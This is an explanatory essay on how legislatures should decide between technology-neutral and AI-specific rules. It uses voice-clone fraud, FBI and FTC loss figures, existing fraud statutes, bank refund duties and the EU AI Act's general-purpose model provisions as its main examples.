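A rule can become obsolete because people stop doing what it regulates, because the reason for it disappears, or because it becomes easier to break or harder to enforce. Radar detectors, for example, help speeding drivers avoid the police. Bennett Moses also describes American states that let farmers claim for damage by wandering cattle only if they had fenced their land. Legislators wanted to keep the range open for grazing, and the rule worked while fences were expensive. Then barbed wire made it cheap to enclose huge areas, and the range closed although the statutes had not changed.

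Most harms that AI amplifies involve this last kind of obsolescence, in which a change in cost makes a rule ineffective even though its wording still covers the conduct. Deepfakes were partly an exception, because some of the old offences did not cover them.

### Who decides, and who has to ask

Crootof and Ard sort legal uncertainty into three kinds, which they illustrate with a self-driving car. People may be unsure whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies to the car, or whether it should. If legislators set the limit because humans react slowly, it may be pointless for a computer, but if they wanted to save fuel, it still makes sense. Finally, it may be unclear who should decide. A court can interpret the limit but has no general power to rewrite it, and a road safety agency may not know about robots.

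They also want lawmakers to say openly whether they start from a permissive or a precautionary position. Under a permissive approach, people who are harmed have to campaign for a rule, while under a precautionary one, companies have to campaign for an exemption. The choice affects which mistakes get corrected, because some groups organise much more easily than others. Fraud victims are scattered and often ashamed, so a law that protects them too little may last longer than one that restricts software companies too much.

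Crootof and Ard favour technology-neutral rules when lawmakers know too little about the size of a problem, when people disagree about what the technology is, or when it is doubtful whether any law applies. General wording can also help lawmakers who disagree about details to agree on an aim. Specific rules are better suited to cases where people need to know exactly what is forbidden, above all in criminal law, or where similar machines pose different dangers, as motorcycles and tractors do. They also suit lawmakers who don't want courts or officials to broaden a rule later. A legislature can start with a neutral ban on obviously harmful conduct and add a specific rule once there is better evidence.

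The argument that naming a technology makes a rule clearer is weaker for AI than for specific drugs and weapons. A chemist can identify a drug, but people still disagree about what counts as AI. A precise technology-neutral rule may therefore be clearer than one that names AI.

### Six questions

Neither framework tells a legislature what to do first. Combined with the experience of phones, signatures, deepfakes, hiring and rents, they suggest six questions, in this order:

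1. Is there more of the harm than there would be without AI? If not, AI is no reason for a new rule, though the old law may still need improving.
2. Does existing law forbid the conduct? If not, the legislature should forbid it in words that cover every method.
3. If the law does forbid it, what stops the law from working: its wording, proof, enforcement or reach?
4. Would a precise rule that names no technology solve that problem? If so, there is no need to define AI.
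5. Is the toolmaker the only one who can prevent the harm, or produce the evidence of it?
6. Can lawmakers define the relevant use of AI, and can enforcers prove it?

A legislature has a good case for naming AI in a rule if no neutral rule would work, the toolmaker can do something nobody else can, and officials can tell who is using the technology. The diagnosis in the middle of the list matters most because each kind of failure has a different remedy.

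| What fails | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | England's 2015 offence left out altered pictures | Change the words |
| Proof | Job applicants can't find out whether a program scored them | Require records |
| Enforcement | Police have no time for the complaint | More staff, or an offence that is easier to prove |
| Reach | The offender is anonymous or abroad | Duties on someone the courts can reach |

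The first few questions resemble the Productivity Commission's steps.

Sometimes nobody has collected the data needed to answer the opening question. A legislature then has to choose between waiting and acting, and LawAI points out that this choice affects who bears the burden first. Preventive rules impose costs first on developers, who usually pass them on to customers. If the legislature waits, victims bear the losses first and may never recover them. A duty to report incidents is a reasonable compromise because it costs fairly little and provides the data to answer the question later.

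### How much fraud uses a cloned voice?

Voice-clone fraud is a good test because almost everyone agrees that it is wrong. A voice clone is a copy of a real person's voice that software makes from a recording. In a typical case, a woman gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson. The caller is crying and says he has crashed a car and needs $9,000 for bail.

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 fraud complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Distress scams, the FBI's term for calls like the grandson's, accounted for just over $5 million of those losses, and AI-assisted romance and confidence scams for $19 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the amounts for investment fraud and for fraudulent business emails, a category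 that includes some voice cloning. The table compares these amounts with the totals in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026).

| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email | $3.05 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

These shares could be too low or too high. Many victims can't tell that a voice or message came from a machine, and the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. But the numbers don't support iTnews's suggestion that most victims of investment fraud failed to recognise AI's role, because many of those frauds may not have used AI at all. The shares could be too high because someone who paid for a worthless "AI trading" program might mention AI in a complaint even if the seller used only an ordinary website.

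The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites research in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. If that rate applied to distress scams and victims reported losses of $5 million, total losses would be about $104 million. But people who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it, so that estimate may be much too high. Estimates for all fraud are just as uncertain. Americans reported $15.9 billion in losses to the FTC and its partners in 2025, while Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) mentions estimates above $500 billion a year.

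The trend is more informative than the totals, and it suggests that AI has played a smaller part than one might expect. Losses reported to the FTC tripled from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT and cheap voice cloning reached the public, then rose by roughly another three-quarters over the next three years. Losses to imposter scams, the category closest to voice cloning, nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, according to the FTC (2026), while losses to all fraud grew more than fivefold. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, although language models had made such messages almost free to write.

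One series of figures does look like the effect of cheaper tools. Reported losses to people impersonating the government rose from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, mostly because the swindlers found more victims. Complaints rose by 87%, while the average loss rose only from about $23,400 to $24,600. Either AI or a few new call centres could have caused that.

AI has probably increased this kind of fraud by making convincing imitations much easier to produce. The size of the increase is unknown, but AI does not explain the whole rise in fraud, which began before 2023.

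### What the law already forbids

The caller who clones the grandson's voice is committing ordinary fraud, which American and English law already cover without new wording. The American wire fraud statute covers any scheme to defraud carried out by wire, radio or television, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases. It names those media because Congress needed a connection with interstate communication, and it applies regardless of what produced the voice. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation in order to gain money or cause a loss.

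A 1991 American statute restricts telephone calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called, but there was real doubt about whether this covered voices generated by AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in a primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission announced a ruling that "artificial" voices include those generated by AI.

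The ruling clarified an old law without adding a new prohibition. This was possible because Congress had described what made these calls a nuisance, the lack of a live speaker. The wording also means that enforcers don't have to prove which method a caller used. If the New Hampshire caller had recorded a human impressionist, the voice would still have been "prerecorded". The restriction doesn't cover a live mimic, and it concerns consent, not deception. The ruling is also less secure than a statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the commission's interpretation of the 1991 act, so a defendant can still dispute what "artificial" means. Congress could settle the word's meaning by adding a one-line definition.

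The FTC has a separate rule, in force since April 2024, against impersonating a business or a government agency. The rule makes it easier for the FTC to seek penalties and refunds, and it applies equally whether the impersonator uses a cloned voice or their own. It doesn't cover impersonating an individual, such as a victim's grandson. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to individuals. One version of the proposal would also have covered companies that supply the means of impersonation when they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use them to impersonate someone. Both parts of the proposal were technology-neutral.

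The main difficulty is catching the caller. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and brought 40 cases involving fraudulent schemes in that financial year. One case can cover thousands of victims, but the gap is still very large. Many offenders are abroad, where the agency may have to hire local lawyers and ask a foreign court for help just to collect evidence. It has brought only about 150 cross-border cases in two decades. By the categories in the table of failures, voice-clone fraud is a problem of enforcement and reach, and a new offence of defrauding people with AI would not solve either problem.

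### Does a human mimic deserve less?

Some American officials have proposed heavier sentences for offenders who use AI. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, compared AI to a firearm and said prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. The QUIET Act, introduced in the House of Representatives a month earlier, would have doubled some penalties for people who use AI to impersonate someone on a call with intent to defraud.

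Suppose two people each trick a grandmother out of $9,000. One uses a cloning program to imitate her grandson. The other is an actor who spends a week studying the grandson's videos and then imitates him perfectly. The victims lose the same amount in the same way, and the actor planned more, so it is hard to see why the actor should get the shorter sentence.

Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) recalls that journalists used to ask the law professor James Boyle about the "Internet angle" on ordinary crimes, such as a murder in which the killer had lured the victim by email. Nobody would have asked about the telephone angle if the killer had called instead.

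The comparison with firearms doesn't fit well either. A robber who carries a gun adds a risk that somebody will die. A cloned voice makes the deception more likely to work, but the harm is still the lost money and distress that any such fraud causes.

The program can also reach many more grandmothers than the actor can, but AI use is a poor proxy for the number of victims. American federal sentencing guidelines already recommend longer sentences for larger losses, more victims and sophisticated methods, whatever the technology. A court can also consider the loss that the offender intended, even if the police stop the scheme after the first call. Easy-to-use AI may make it harder to argue that a method was sophisticated, since the offender may have done little more than upload a recording.

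Proving AI use would also be hard, because few victims record the call. As the deterrence example showed, a longer sentence does little to deter crime if the chance of punishment is close to zero.

### Stopping the money

If the courts can't reach the caller, the law can place duties on the companies the caller relies on, such as the victim's bank. The FBI runs a process for asking banks to freeze stolen money before it moves on. In 2025 it used this process in 3,900 cases, in which thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. A delay of a few hours can make a large difference to whether the money is frozen. The rate for all fraud would be far lower, because these were cases where someone raised the alarm quickly enough to be worth pursuing.

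Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of payment fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives both banks a reason to question an unusual transfer.

The FTC can also act against phone and payment companies without a law on AI. It says that acting against American companies that help foreign fraudsters is a top priority. It has warned more than 30 internet phone companies about the illegal calls they let into the country, and the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it had handled money for tech-support scammers.

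A neutral rule can deal with much of the problem, and the toolmaker is not the only one who can prevent the harm. A company that sells voice cloning can still help by making the speaker read out a random sentence before it copies the voice. English law already makes it a crime to supply a program knowing that it is designed for fraud, or intending that someone use it for fraud, but this doesn't cover a supplier who is merely careless. A narrow duty on commercial cloning services to check consent would fill this gap, and their use of AI would be easy to prove because they advertise it. But the benefit may be small, because offenders can download a cloning program and run it themselves.

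The answers to the six questions therefore support stronger duties on banks and phone companies and perhaps a consent check for cloning services, but not an AI-specific offence or sentence.

### Definitions that catch the wrong machines

A consent check would need a definition of the services it covers, and legislatures have found such definitions difficult to write. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to confusion between task-specific systems and general-purpose models. Developers train a task-specific system on examples with known answers to do one job, such as predicting which borrowers will repay. They train a general-purpose model to fill in missing pieces of enormous quantities of text or other data, and people can then use it for many jobs that nobody trained it to do.

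One New York bill defined AI by its ability to "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", although some of its provisions were clearly meant to stop people stealing the files of large generative models. Taken literally, that definition covers a satnav and arguably leaves out a program that only produces speech. A New Mexico bill included generated content in its definition, but it required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors that affected a credit score, such as income and past defaults, but there is no comparable list for a paragraph from a chatbot.

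Technical definitions aren't necessarily better. Wang and colleagues note that billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and particular designs are features of how engineers build models today. The training method is also an imperfect guide, since some systems trained by filling in gaps do not write fluent text. A statute that recognised only predictive tools and large general-purpose models could also miss voice-cloning programs, which generate content as chatbots do but perform only one task, as credit-scoring tools do.

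Here are four ways a legislature might describe the target of a law on voice-clone fraud.

| Wording | What it catches needlessly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Satnavs and spam filters | Arguably, a voice generator |
| A model with more than 10 billion parameters | Chatbots that cannot speak | A small cloning program |
| Software that generates speech | Screen readers for blind people | A human mimic |
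| Imitating a real person's voice, by any means, to obtain money by deception | Very little | Suppliers who don't take part in the fraud |

The last wording is best for the offence, which fraud law already covers. For the duty on suppliers, a workable definition would be "a service that produces speech in the voice of a particular real person from recordings of that person". This describes a function, so it applies whatever model the company uses. It also excludes screen readers with invented voices. A legislature would have to decide how to treat people who want to preserve a voice they are losing to illness, but they can easily pass a consent check.

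Wang and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate uses and effects and rely sparingly on technical measurements. They think rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow, because the same model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. Their argument is persuasive for most amplified harms, but a law can apply to a general-purpose system and still concern one effect. The European ban on nudifying, for example, requires safeguards against a particular kind of picture.

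### How Europe's law on uses came to cover models

The European Commission tried to regulate uses of AI when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It wanted a definition of AI that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and it sorted systems by how people would use them. The proposal banned a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring. It placed detailed duties on high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and policing, required chatbots to identify themselves, and left most other systems alone.

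This plan assumed that a system had an intended purpose when its maker put it on the market. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose. The same model could mark an essay, which might be a high-risk use, or suggest a recipe. Its developer couldn't know how it would be used, and a business that adapted it to mark essays hadn't trained it and couldn't easily check how it was built.

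Legislators therefore added duties for general-purpose models. All suppliers of these models must provide technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exemptions for openly published models. Suppliers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

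A common rule of thumb shows how the threshold works. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24,

which is just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens the result is 1.02 × 10^25, just above it. The second model is unlikely to be much more dangerous than the first. The threshold is only a presumption, though. The Commission can designate a model below it, and a supplier above it can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

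A company can work out in advance whether it is likely to cross the threshold, which is the usual advantage of a bright-line rule. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so the threshold is a plausible first filter for dangers that come from great capability. But it is almost useless for voice-clone fraud, because a cloning program needs far less computation.

The added rules did make the Act less neutral, as critics said. Without them, though, it would have placed few requirements on the companies whose models were spreading fastest, and it would have been outdated before it came into force in August 2024. In this case, adding technology-specific rules made the law last longer, because the original wording relied on an unstated assumption about how people would sell AI.

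Lawmakers have kept changing the Act. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The 2026 regulation that added the ban on nudifying also postponed most duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The Act now has rules about uses, models and one specific kind of output.

### Keeping a special rule up to date

Dickinson calls the rules that legislatures write for new technologies "bespoke but brittle". The description fits Utah's signature law and Britain's first phone rule, so anyone who writes an AI-specific rule should plan for it to go wrong. Legislatures can do this in several ways, each with drawbacks.

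Defining the technology by function lets a rule cover new products without amendment, but it leaves borderline cases uncertain. A definition of voice cloning based on what the service does will cover next year's software, but someone will have to decide whether it also covers a film studio that restores a dead actor's voice. The rule's scope can also grow without anyone choosing to expand it, as happened when telephones acquired processors and came under the American definition of a computer.

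Adding an updatable list to a general duty gives more certainty. A statute might require banks to take reasonable steps against impersonation fraud, while a regulator lists steps it will accept, such as holding a customer's first large payment to a stranger for a day. Fraudsters can also read the list, so if the delay starts at $1,000, they will ask for $990. The regulator therefore has to revise the list often and needs staff who can do so.

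The list also moves power away from elected legislators. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add some high-risk uses without a full new law, although the Parliament and the member states can object. Much of the technical detail comes from European standards bodies, where industry has strong influence. The Commission cannot add to the Act's list of banned practices in this way, so the nudifying ban needed a new regulation. The ban took effect about eleven months after the Grok episode began, which was a long wait for the people in the pictures even though it is quick for legislation. Requiring a full vote is reasonable for a ban, because a mistaken ban does more harm than a mistake in a list of acceptable safeguards.

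A review date is the least burdensome option and the least effective. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, and to review other parts every four years, but nobody has to act on the results. A review is more useful if the statute requires officials to collect specific evidence, because otherwise they may have learned nothing new by the review date.

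A sunset clause forces the legislature to decide whether to keep a rule. Ohm thinks technology-specific wording can have a similar effect, and so do Crootof and Ard. But a rule worded this way can become obsolete while its purpose remains. Bennett Moses gives the example of a 1992 American statute that compensated copyright owners for digital copying. Congress had designed it around digital tapes, so it provided nothing for the vast amount of copying people later did over the internet.

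Whether a sunset clause is worth having depends largely on how well the legislature works. Suppose an AI-specific duty costs companies $10 million a year. There is a 60% chance that it prevents $30 million of harm a year, for a net benefit of $20 million, and a 40% chance that it prevents nothing. If a useless permanent rule would survive for ten years before anyone repealed it, the expected waste is

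40% × $10 million × 10 = $40 million.

A sunset clause avoids that waste, but the legislature may let a useful rule lapse by accident. If there is a 20% chance of this and it takes two years to restore the rule, the expected loss is

60% × 20% × $20 million × 2 = $4.8 million.

The sunset clause is clearly better here. But in a deadlocked legislature, the chance of an accidental lapse might be 50%, and restoring the rule might take ten years. The expected loss from a lapse would then be $60 million, and the permanent rule would be better even though it may be useless.

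Companies may also put off spending money to comply with a duty that could soon expire, and lobbyists get another chance to weaken it at each renewal. These drawbacks are easier to accept if the sunset clause covers only the special rule, such as a consent check for cloning services, and leaves the law on fraud and bank refunds in force.
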